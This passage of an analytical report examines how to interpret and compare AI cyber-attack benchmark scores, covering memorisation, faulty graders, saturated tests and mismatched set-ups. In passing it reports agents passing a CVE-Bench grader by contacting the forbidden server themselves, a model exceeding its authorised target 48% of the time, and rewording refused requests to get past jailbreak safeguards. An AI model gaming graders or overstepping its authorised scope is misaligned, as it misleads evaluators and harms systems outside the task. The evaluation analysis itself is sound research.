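Two benchmarks may also test the same model under different safeguards. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley used GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's general service. It built primitives inside V8 on 13 flaws, so OpenAI's filters can't have blocked it as completely as they did in ExploitGym's filtered test.

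OpenAI measures safeguards with jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get a model to give forbidden help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also the more capable attacker. This is compatible with its higher refusal rate because one result measures what the model can do and the other measures how often it refuses to help. An attacker can reword a refused request and try again, so 91.5% is not the share of attackers that Astra would stop.

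AISI normally removes the providers' filters for its cyber tests, as it did for Zero Energy. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that these conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". They are still the right conditions for a government that needs to know what could happen if safeguards failed.

Even "safeguards on" can mean several things, because providers restrict some customers more than others. OpenAI makes its models refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and offers vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from leading models. A security team that wants to know whether a model will help with its work will learn more from a test that used the same kind of account as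 the team's.

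## Memorised fixes, faulty tasks and full marks

A score can mislead even when the report states the runs, budget, protections and rule for success. The answers may have been in the model's training data, some tasks or graders may be faulty, or the benchmark may have become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

### What a model may have seen before

When a security flaw is fixed, the patch and a bug report are usually on the internet, sometimes along with a complete exploit and a written explanation of it. Language models are trained on huge amounts of internet text, which may include any of these.

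The amount of solution material already published varies even within one benchmark. Wang and colleagues took some of ExploitGym's Linux tasks from a programme whose entries come with full exploits and detailed write-ups. Others came from an automated testing service that supplies a program to trigger the flaw but no exploit. Wang and colleagues don't have a reference exploit for every task, and they see one advantage in this, since a model can't memorise a solution that nobody has published.

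Benchmark builders often choose recent problems to reduce the risk that a model has memorised the solutions. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI systems that carry out simulated attacks, notes that Cybench used competition challenges from 2022 to 2024 for this reason. This protection weakens over time, because the training data for a 2026 model could include two years or more of discussion about those challenges.

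Later models could also learn from what worked on ExploitBench, because Lee and Brumley published its code and the transcripts of all runs by publicly available models. The grader uses random challenges, so an answer copied with its old memory addresses fails, but a model that remembers the method can still pass. In the transcripts, Lee and Brumley saw models apply general techniques to the given patch, much as a human expert would, rather than recite published exploits, though they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

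### OpenAI's test on newer flaws

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI believes that exposure to old flaws may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 flaw but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that one to achieve code execution. Memorised flaws can therefore help a model even when the task is about a flaw it hasn't memorised.

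The same run casts doubt on the grader. Lee and Brumley argue that ExploitBench doesn't need ExploitGym's extra check on which flaw the agent used. But OpenAI cites the run as a reason to think the score is inflated, which suggests that the run earned credit.

To reduce the effect of memorisation, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

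| | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20 |
| Target | V8 by itself | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| What the score counts | Best result from five runs, with partial credit | Rate of code execution |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

OpenAI reports two scores for Sol on the newer set. The results table lists 5.5%, but in a note below it OpenAI calls that figure an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The 5.5% is the correct score under the standard limit, but 11.5% is the better estimate of what Sol can do. Astra's score is about seven times the lower figure and a little over three times the higher one. OpenAI doesn't say whether a looser limit would also raise Astra's score, but Astra used far fewer tokens,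 so it probably had less to gain.

Astra's scores of 100% and 39.0% measure different things, so the fall isn't necessarily due to memory. By September, OpenAI was giving full credit for any flaw on which at least one of the five runs achieved code execution, and partial credit for the rest. Under this rule, a model can score 100% only by achieving code execution on all 41 flaws, so partial credit can't explain Astra's fall. It could explain much of Sol's, because the 78.5% may include partial credit for many flaws on which Sol never achieved code execution.

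The number of runs matters more for Astra. If the newer score also counted the best of several runs, it would be a multiple of 5%, since there are 20 flaws, or of 2.5% if V8 and Chrome counted separately. None of the three published figures is a multiple of either, so the newer score is almost certainly an average over runs. If all the flaws were equally hard and failures were random, a model that succeeds in 39% of single runs would solve about 92% of the flaws at least once in five runs. The real figure would be lower, but the scoring rule alone could account for a large part of the gap.

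Other differences make the newer set harder. It includes whole Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow code execution. With only 20 flaws, the margin of error on 39.0% could be as wide as 21 points either way. To find out how much memorisation contributes, OpenAI would have to compare old and new flaws of similar difficulty, on the same kind of target, with the same scoring rule.

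Astra's lead over Sol is much easier to interpret, because both models faced the same new flaws. Astra also led in other tests where memory can't help much. It was well ahead on SRE-Bench, which uses privately written programs. It solved 10 of the 22 challenges on Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test in which all but one of the flaws were zero-days, while Sol solved 1. Astra also found and used two zero-days while working on the June–August set. Exposure may well have inflated Astra's 100% score, but Astra is clearly a stronger attacker than Sol even without that advantage.

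### Newer flaws for CyberGym's kind of task

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses flaws newer than those in CyberGym. In 60 tasks, the agent gets a program's source code but no description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the faulty version. In another 56, it gets the crashing input and must repair the program without changing how it otherwise behaves.

On the November leaderboard, a model called Wonder came first with 80.4%. The overall score appears to be the average of the crash and repair scores, so Wonder must have solved at least 60% of the crash tasks even if it made every repair correctly. This is good evidence that models can find flaws that CyberGym never contained. It is weaker evidence that they can do so without relying on memory, because a flaw can be newer than CyberGym and still predate a model's training cutoff. The scores can't be compared directly with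 CyberGym's, because half of each one comes from repairs and the crash tasks give the agent less help.

Some of the low scores are probably due to refusals. GPT-6 Astra came 45th out of 48 with 41.1%, exactly the score a model would get if it failed all 60 crash tasks and passed 46 of the 56 repairs. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, and OpenAI says the released version of Astra refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in one entry and 74.6% in another marked "CVP", apparently Anthropic's programme that lifts filters for approved security researchers.

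Scores can stay high on new data. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested agents that sort real flaws from false alarms. One agent scored 95.5% on flaws from 10 to 12 months after its model's training cutoff. The measure, F1, combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of real flaws it caught. The researchers also gave three models only the file names from an older public test and asked which files were vulnerable. The models got between 49.8% and 51.6% right, no better than guessing, so they hadn't memorised the labels. But a model could fail this test and still remember the code, and sorting alarms is a different job from writing exploits.

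Benchmark builders can also keep the answers private. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if a flaw in a borrowed component makes a product exploitable. Security experts wrote the answers and never published them, so the agents could search the web for background without finding the answers. The builders also removed the code's version history, which could reveal how the developers had responded to the flaw.

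### Tasks and graders that don't work

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a trustworthy benchmark. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass an answer if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

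Faulty tasks and graders can raise or lower scores. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than an agent using GPT-4o, because some requests were impossible and the grader accepted an empty reply. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had broken because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 points.

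Zhu, Jin and colleagues then used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench and found two serious faults in its grader. In one kind of database attack, the agent uses a deliberate delay to work out what the database contains. The grader looked for the delay command in the database's log, where it could appear even if the database never executed it. In another attack, the agent has to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves.

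According to the paper, the first fault inflated agents' performance by 32.5% and the second by 10%. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes these figures as the largest drops in success rates after the repairs, and says the faults affected nine and three tasks respectively. These can't be drops in the overall score, because nine of the benchmark's 40 tasks are worth only 22.5 points and three are worth 7.5. They are probably drops in the success rate on the affected tasks. If so, the repairs would lower an agent's overall score by at most about 7 points and 1 point respectively.

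The second fault was discovered because an agent using GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept solving a task that should have been hard for it. The repaired version also fixes two tasks that counted a failed login as a success and one that left the administrator's page open to anyone. It also generates new secrets, in case the old ones are in training data.

Old versions of a benchmark stay in use long after its faults are fixed. *CyberEvolver* switched to a later version of CVE-Bench because of these problems, but OpenAI was still using version 1.0 in July 2026, a year after Zhu, Jin and colleagues published their findings. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had fixed the faults in its own copy. If it hadn't, some of its reported successes may be false.

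OpenAI did find and fix a fault in SEC-bench Pro. The public grader couldn't reliably tell whether a crash came from the intended part of the source code, which put a ceiling on scores. For Astra's test, OpenAI added an agent that reads the record of each run and checks whether repairing the intended files stops the crash. Astra scored 85.4% and Sol 79.1% with this grader, so neither score is directly comparable with the results that OpenAI published in July. (Model judges make mistakes too, as ExploitGym's did in validation.)

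An evaluation must also be isolated so that an agent can't reach the answers or systems outside the test. OpenAI rebuilt its ExploitGym set-up in hardened, closed environments for this reason.

Impossible tasks are harder to identify than bad graders, because a failure looks the same whether the task is impossible or just very hard. In May, all of Wang and colleagues' runs together solved 239 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. By September, Astra alone was scoring 42.4% on OpenAI's 869 tasks, or about 368. Many of the tasks that nobody had solved in May were therefore possible. Nobody knows how many of the remaining tasks are possible, so 42.4% could be much closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

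Impossible tasks distort a single score more than they distort a comparison between models. If 5 of the 20 flaws in OpenAI's newer set can't lead to code execution, Astra succeeded in 52% of its runs on the rest and Sol in 15%. Both figures are higher than on the full set, but Astra's is still about three times Sol's. A grader that accepts wrong answers is a bigger problem for comparisons, because it raises the scores of only the models that give those answers.

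### When the best models score nearly 100%

A few faulty tasks can decide the ranking when every model scores close to the maximum, though they hardly matter when the scores are far apart. In this invented example, a benchmark has 40 tasks, and the grader for three of them rejects correct answers and accepts a shortcut that only the B models take.

| Model | Sound tasks solved (of 37) | Faulty tasks passed (of 3) | Score |
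|---|---|---|---|
| Old A | 25 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Old B | 15 | 3 | 45.0% |
| New A | 36 | 0 | 90.0% |
| New B | 34 | 3 | 92.5% |

Old A easily outscores Old B despite the faulty tasks. New A is also better than New B, but it scores lower. The faulty tasks account for only 3 of Old A's 15 failures, but for 3 of New A's 4. As models improve, faulty tasks tend to make up a larger share of their failures.

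CVE-Bench had reached this stage by February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on version 1.0, according to a list of results in *CyberEvolver*. The main repairs in version 2.0 affected up to 15 of the 40 tasks, easily enough to change which of two models scoring around 90% ranks higher.

Scores can also bunch together well below 100%. Twenty entries on the CyberBench leaderboard score between 72% and 80.4%, and a single task is worth nearly a point. Fourth and eighth place are 1.1 points apart, so one or two doubtful tasks could reverse their order. Vals AI has already limited the repair half of the benchmark to 56 tasks it can grade reliably, and warns against comparing the new scores with those from the first version.

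Astra already gets full marks on ExploitBench with the least reasoning. The benchmark can therefore no longer show whether more reasoning helps Astra, or whether the next model is better.

OpenAI first responded to an exhausted benchmark by finding harder tasks of the same kind, which is how it built its second capture-the-flag set. It chose tasks that an earlier model rarely solved. This method can collect broken tasks, because models fail those too, but Sol scored 96.7%, so very few of the tasks can have been impossible. OpenAI retired the set within two months of reporting that score.

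Irregular moved to real products with FrontierCyber, which left far more room for improvement than its Atomic Challenges. The results by difficulty appear in OpenAI's July system card:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11% | 6% |
| Medium | 12% | 6% |
| Hard | 5% | 4% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges were too hard to show a difference between these two models, whereas an exhausted benchmark is too easy. They may be useful for later models.

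Newer and private tests are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI hasn't published the names of the software in Sandbox Bench because the makers are still fixing the flaws. Tests built on new flaws also go out of date quickly. The training data for a 2027 model may include descriptions of every flaw in the June–August set, so OpenAI will need newer flaws to test that model, and will have to run Astra on them too to compare the two.

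## Comparing two published scores

People who need to know which of two models is better at hacking can rarely run the tests themselves, so they usually have to compare scores from two different documents. If neither chance nor a difference in set-up is likely to explain the gap between the scores, the models can be ranked. In other cases only a rough ordering is possible, because one model is probably ahead but the size of its lead is unreliable. For many pairs of scores, the difference in set-up could explain the whole gap, so the scores can't be compared.

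This invented example shows how easily the order can change. Two systems get three runs at each of five tasks.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: successful runs | 3 | 2 |
| Task 2: successful runs | 3 | 1 |
| Task 3: successful runs | 3 | 1 |
| Task 4: successful runs | 0 | 1 |
| Task 5: successful runs | 0 | 1 |
| Average success rate (pass@1) | 60% | 40% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 60% | 100% |
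| Tasks solved in every run | 60% | 0% |

System A leads by 20 percentage points on average success, but System B leads by 40 points if one success in three attempts is enough. If A's maker publishes the average and B's maker publishes the best of three, readers see 60% and 100% and may conclude that B is far better. Comparing results task by task doesn't settle which system is better, because A did better on three tasks and B on two.

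### Five steps

1. **Look for one study that tested both systems.** A single evaluator is more likely to have used the same tasks, limits and grader for both. If there is no such study, look for a third model that appears in both documents. A change in its score suggests how much the set-ups differ.
2. **Write down the six facts for each score**, from what was evaluated to what counted as success. If a report leaves one out, treat it as unknown instead of assuming that it matches.
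3. **Match the runs and the spending.** A system that had more attempts or a larger budget may owe its lead to them.
4. **Compare results task by task.** Tasks that both systems solved, or both failed, don't help to show which is better. The evidence comes from the tasks where they differ.
5. **Decide whether the claim is about a model or a system.** If the harness or the number of agents changed along with the model, the scores compare whole systems.

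### Three scores for GPT-5.5

ExploitGym is a good test of this procedure because the same models have several published scores on it. In May, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks, or 13.4%. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which announced new security tools on 22 June, reported a score of 25.95% for the same model.

| Fact | 13.4% (May) | 25.95% (June) |
|---|---|---|
| What was evaluated | GPT-5.5 in Codex, at "xhigh" reasoning effort | GPT-5.5; no harness or effort given |
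| How many runs | One per task | Not stated |
| Which budget | Two hours | Not stated |
| What the agent was told | Source code, a description and a crashing input | Not stated |
| Which protections and safeguards were on | Main protections and provider's filters off | Not stated |
| What counted as success | A flag captured through the intended flaw | A working exploit that achieves code execution; no mention of the intended flaw |

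OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. If each task had one run, 25.95% fits 233 successes out of 898 tasks. No whole number of successes out of the 869 tasks OpenAI used in July gives that percentage, so a smaller task set probably doesn't explain the difference. A total of 233 would be 113 more than GPT-5.5 solved in May, and six fewer than the 239 that all of Wang and colleagues' runs solved together.

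GPT-5.5 also scored much higher on another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, in June (63.1%) than in July (45.8%). OpenAI may therefore have tested GPT-5.5 more generously on both benchmarks in June, perhaps with larger budgets or more runs. A looser rule for success could also explain much of the ExploitGym gap. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 would have scored 23.4% if every captured flag had counted. These are only possible explanations, and the two scores can't show whether GPT-5.5 improved between May and June.

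OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model family, reports a third score for GPT-5.5, 15.1% with a two-hour limit. This is much closer to the original 13.4%. The smaller task set can explain little of the remaining difference, because even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 29 missing tasks in May, removing them would have raised its score only to 13.8%.

Speed may explain some of the remaining difference, because OpenAI ran the July test on an experimental service that responds faster than the one its customers use, so a model could do more work in two hours. OpenAI had already used this service for ExploitGym in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published four days after the 25.95% figure. OpenAI may also have tested a newer snapshot of GPT-5.5, since it warns that its comparison scores come from recent versions of older models.

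### How GPT-5.6 Sol went from 33.7% to 30.3%

These are the main ExploitGym scores for OpenAI's models, with one Claude model for comparison.

| Published | Model | Score | Time limit | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 2 hours | 898 |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | Not stated | Not stated |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Not stated | Not stated |
| July | GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 2 hours | 869 |
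| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9% | 2 hours | 869 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.7% | 6 hours | 869 |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | None | Not stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | None | Not stated |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | Not stated | Not stated |
| November | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | Not stated | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's July results table lists Sol's 33.7% beside GPT-5.5's 15.1%, but Sol had six hours and GPT-5.5 had two. With two hours each, Sol scored 24.9%, about two thirds higher than GPT-5.5. With six hours, Sol's score was more than twice GPT-5.5's two-hour score. Sol is still clearly ahead when both have two hours, since a gap of almost ten points on 869 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

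Sol's score had fallen to 30.3% by September, even though OpenAI had removed the six-hour limit. More time shouldn't make a model solve fewer tasks, so something else must explain the fall. If both scores came from single runs, luck alone would produce a gap this large at most about one time in eight.

The most likely explanation is a new version of the test. In August, OpenAI said it had moved ExploitGym to a new internal implementation with isolated environments and strict monitoring for misbehaviour. The stricter environment could have prevented some of Sol's successes. In a separate test of difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. But OpenAI doesn't say that the new implementation lowered Sol's score.

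The number of runs or tasks may also have changed. Neither Astra's 42.4% nor GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% matches a whole number of successes out of 869. The scores could be averages over several runs, or OpenAI could have changed the task set.

Other benchmarks also gave different scores for the same model.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5, June → July | GPT-5.6 Sol, July → September |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 25.95% → 15.1% | 33.7% → 30.3% |
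| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% → 45.8% | 71.2% → 79.1% |
| ExploitBench | No June score | 73.5% → 78.5% |

OpenAI changed the SEC-bench Pro grader before September, which may explain the rise in the model's score on that benchmark. The same model's scores changed by 3 to 17 points between announcements, so a gap of that size between two models in separate announcements is weak evidence that one is better.

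### What the later ExploitGym scores support

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with further training for security work. OpenAI announced it on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The two November scores come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), a news report on that announcement.

| Pair | What it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July, two hours each | Ranking: Sol ahead | Same tasks and limit, large gap |
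| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, September | Ranking: Astra ahead | OpenAI removed the limit for both; 12-point gap |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, November | Rough ordering: GPT-6 Cyber ahead | Large gap in one announcement, but few conditions reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, September | Rough ordering: Astra ahead | Large gap, but the harnesses and limits may differ |
| GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6 Cyber in November | Weak rough ordering: GPT-6 Cyber ahead | It is built on Astra, but the gap is only six points |
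| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, September | No ranking | They differ by 0.1 points |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and GPT-5.6-Cyber in November | No comparison | The test changed in between |

The last pair is the most misleading. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber when OpenAI compared the two on its new implementation in August. But the newer model appears worse in this pair, where it scores 32.1% and its predecessor scores 39.5%.

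OpenAI says the Fable score comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, so ordinary Fable customers might not get the same results.

Readers can link separate studies through a model that appears in both. Sol beat GPT-5.5 in July and Astra beat Sol in September, so Astra is very probably better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of task. The size of that lead is harder to estimate. Dividing Astra's 42.4% by GPT-5.5's 15.1% doesn't measure it, because Astra had no time limit and OpenAI had changed the test.

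The size of a lead also depends on the benchmark. GPT-6 Cyber's ExploitGym score is 1.6 times Sol's September score. But Bot Mutiny reports that in another OpenAI test, which used the same research harness for both models, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux flaws, nearly six times as many as Sol's 166.

### Did GPT-5.5 equal Mythos Preview?

In spring 2026, people disagreed about whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 also did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

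A difference of one run in ten can't show whether one model is better or the two are equal. The name "Mythos Preview" was also ambiguous. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it referred to both an early internal version and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The early version really was close to GPT-5.5.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Even this gap isn't conclusive on its own, because two equally good models would show one at least as large about 17% of the time.

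Epoch AI adds that models were already close to the highest achievable score on many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons. On CyberGym, for example, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them, and suspects that the real ceiling is lower than the 95% this implies. Two models with very different abilities could both score just below such a ceiling.

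The two models' scores differed more on harder benchmarks. This table sorts the 898 tasks in Wang and colleagues' main ExploitGym test by which of the two models solved them.

| | GPT-5.5 solved | GPT-5.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview solved** | 91 | 66 |
| **Mythos Preview failed** | 29 | 712 |

Of the 95 tasks that only one model solved, Mythos Preview solved 66 and GPT-5.5 solved 29. If the models were equally good, each should solve about half, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand (by McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two results differ). Mythos Preview's lead is about 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 6. Treating the results as coming from two unrelated sets of tasks would widen the interval to about 1 to 7.5.

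The test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but differences in set-up could still explain it. Each model ran in its own maker's tool. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that all models had identical prompts, while Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions. GPT-5.5 ran out of time more often, so a longer limit might have changed the gap. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel tasks. ExploitGym therefore supports a ranking of these two combinations of model and tool under a two-hour limit, but the ranking does not hold for every kind of target.

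ExploitBench supports ranking the models themselves, because both ran in the same harness. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself, and Lee and Brumley verified the results. Cheng and colleagues report that, counting runs with and without automatic reminders, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none. OpenAI's July table also shows Mythos Preview well ahead on ExploitBench, with 74.2% to GPT-5.5's 47.9%, and OpenAI has no commercial reason to favour Anthropic's model.

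Results on complete attacks are closer. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's figures imply about 25% for GPT-5.5. Irregular told Epoch AI that the results from different companies are comparable, but a four-point gap on about ten scenarios is too small to rank the two models.

### What a combined index can repair

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, based on its more general Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index uses all the scores together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. Models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap.

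On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The intervals overlap slightly, but both leads are measured from the same trend line, so some of the uncertainty affects both models equally. An interval for the difference between the models would be a better test of whether one is ahead than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

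Combining benchmarks helps when some tests are exhausted, because harder benchmarks can show a gap that easier ones don't. Epoch AI also adjusted for impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws probably allow code execution with the protections off, so it treated 65% as the maximum score. Its results were much the same with any maximum of 50% or more. If the 65% estimate is right and also applies to OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% is about three quarters of the achievable maximum.

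An index can also combine benchmarks with different scoring rules if each benchmark uses the same rule for every model. Epoch AI used pass@1 for AISI's tasks, pass@8 for attacks on smart contracts, pass@12 for OpenAI's capture-the-flag set and pass@16 for OpenAI's simulated networks. Extra attempts raise every model's score, which makes a benchmark look easier without necessarily favouring any model.

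Combining benchmark scores into an index can't correct a set-up that favours one model on a benchmark. If the extra instructions helped Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, they also raised its index score. An index also can't include results that aren't published in a suitable form. The April version of Mythos Preview was the only model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, but Epoch AI had to leave this result out because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps.

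An index also covers only the skills its benchmarks test. Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, so the index supports the claim that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into attacks. It is much weaker evidence about which model is better at finding flaws.

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview's release. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits to organisations that searched their software with the model. Without knowing how much they spent on searching before and after the release, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget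 is unclear.

### FrontierCyber's changing challenges

GPT-5.6 Sol received two different scores on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, within about two months. In July, Irregular reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. In September, it reported that Sol solved 34 of 226 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The July breakdown by level comes from OpenAI.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
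|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 9 (0%) | 0% | 0% |
| All | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 34 of 226 (15.0%) | 86 of 226 (38.1%) |

Sol's overall score rose by more than half, and its score on Hard challenges almost tripled. Adding 29 new challenges to the old 197 probably doesn't account for this by itself. If Sol's results on the old challenges had stayed the same, it would have had to solve 15 of the 29 new ones, a much higher success rate than before. Irregular doesn't explain the change, but it may also have replaced old challenges, moved some between levels or repeated the tests with a different harness.

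The level names are also a poor guide to how hard the challenges were for Sol. Irregular predicts the difficulty before testing and adjusts it later. In September, Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

Astra was two and a half times as successful as Sol on the same set of challenges, but comparing Astra's September score with Sol's July score would suggest it was four times as successful. The comparison on the same challenges clearly supports ranking Astra above Sol. Irregular doesn't say which challenges both models solved, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap, even if they solved none of the same ones.

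July's comparison with GPT-5.5 is much weaker. Irregular ran slightly different numbers of challenges for the two models because some devices weren't available. OpenAI's counts for GPT-5.5 add up to 11 of 205, or 5.4%, compared with 9.6% for Sol. If the models were equally good, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten. Sol also did slightly better on CyScenarioBench, so these results support a rough ordering, in line with Irregular's description of Sol as "slightly stronger".

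### A better model or a bigger team

Irregular's July scores for FrontierCyber come from whichever harness worked best. This is a sensible way to estimate what a model can do, but if the best harness differs between two models, the comparison is between two combinations of model and harness.

The same caution applies when a company sells one model in several forms. In July, OpenAI introduced "ultra", a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2% on SEC-bench Pro by itself and 74.3% in ultra. The model is the same, so the higher score is evidence for the four-agent system. The gain is about six of the 183 tasks. Ultra also uses more tokens, so the two scores can't show whether coordination or the extra tokens helped.

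In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, the highest score it had measured "from a single model". That phrase distinguishes the claim from one about combined systems such as Microsoft's, which had already scored 88.45% in May. Both companies could truthfully claim a record, but a customer choosing between the two products would still need a test with the same tasks, rules and spending.
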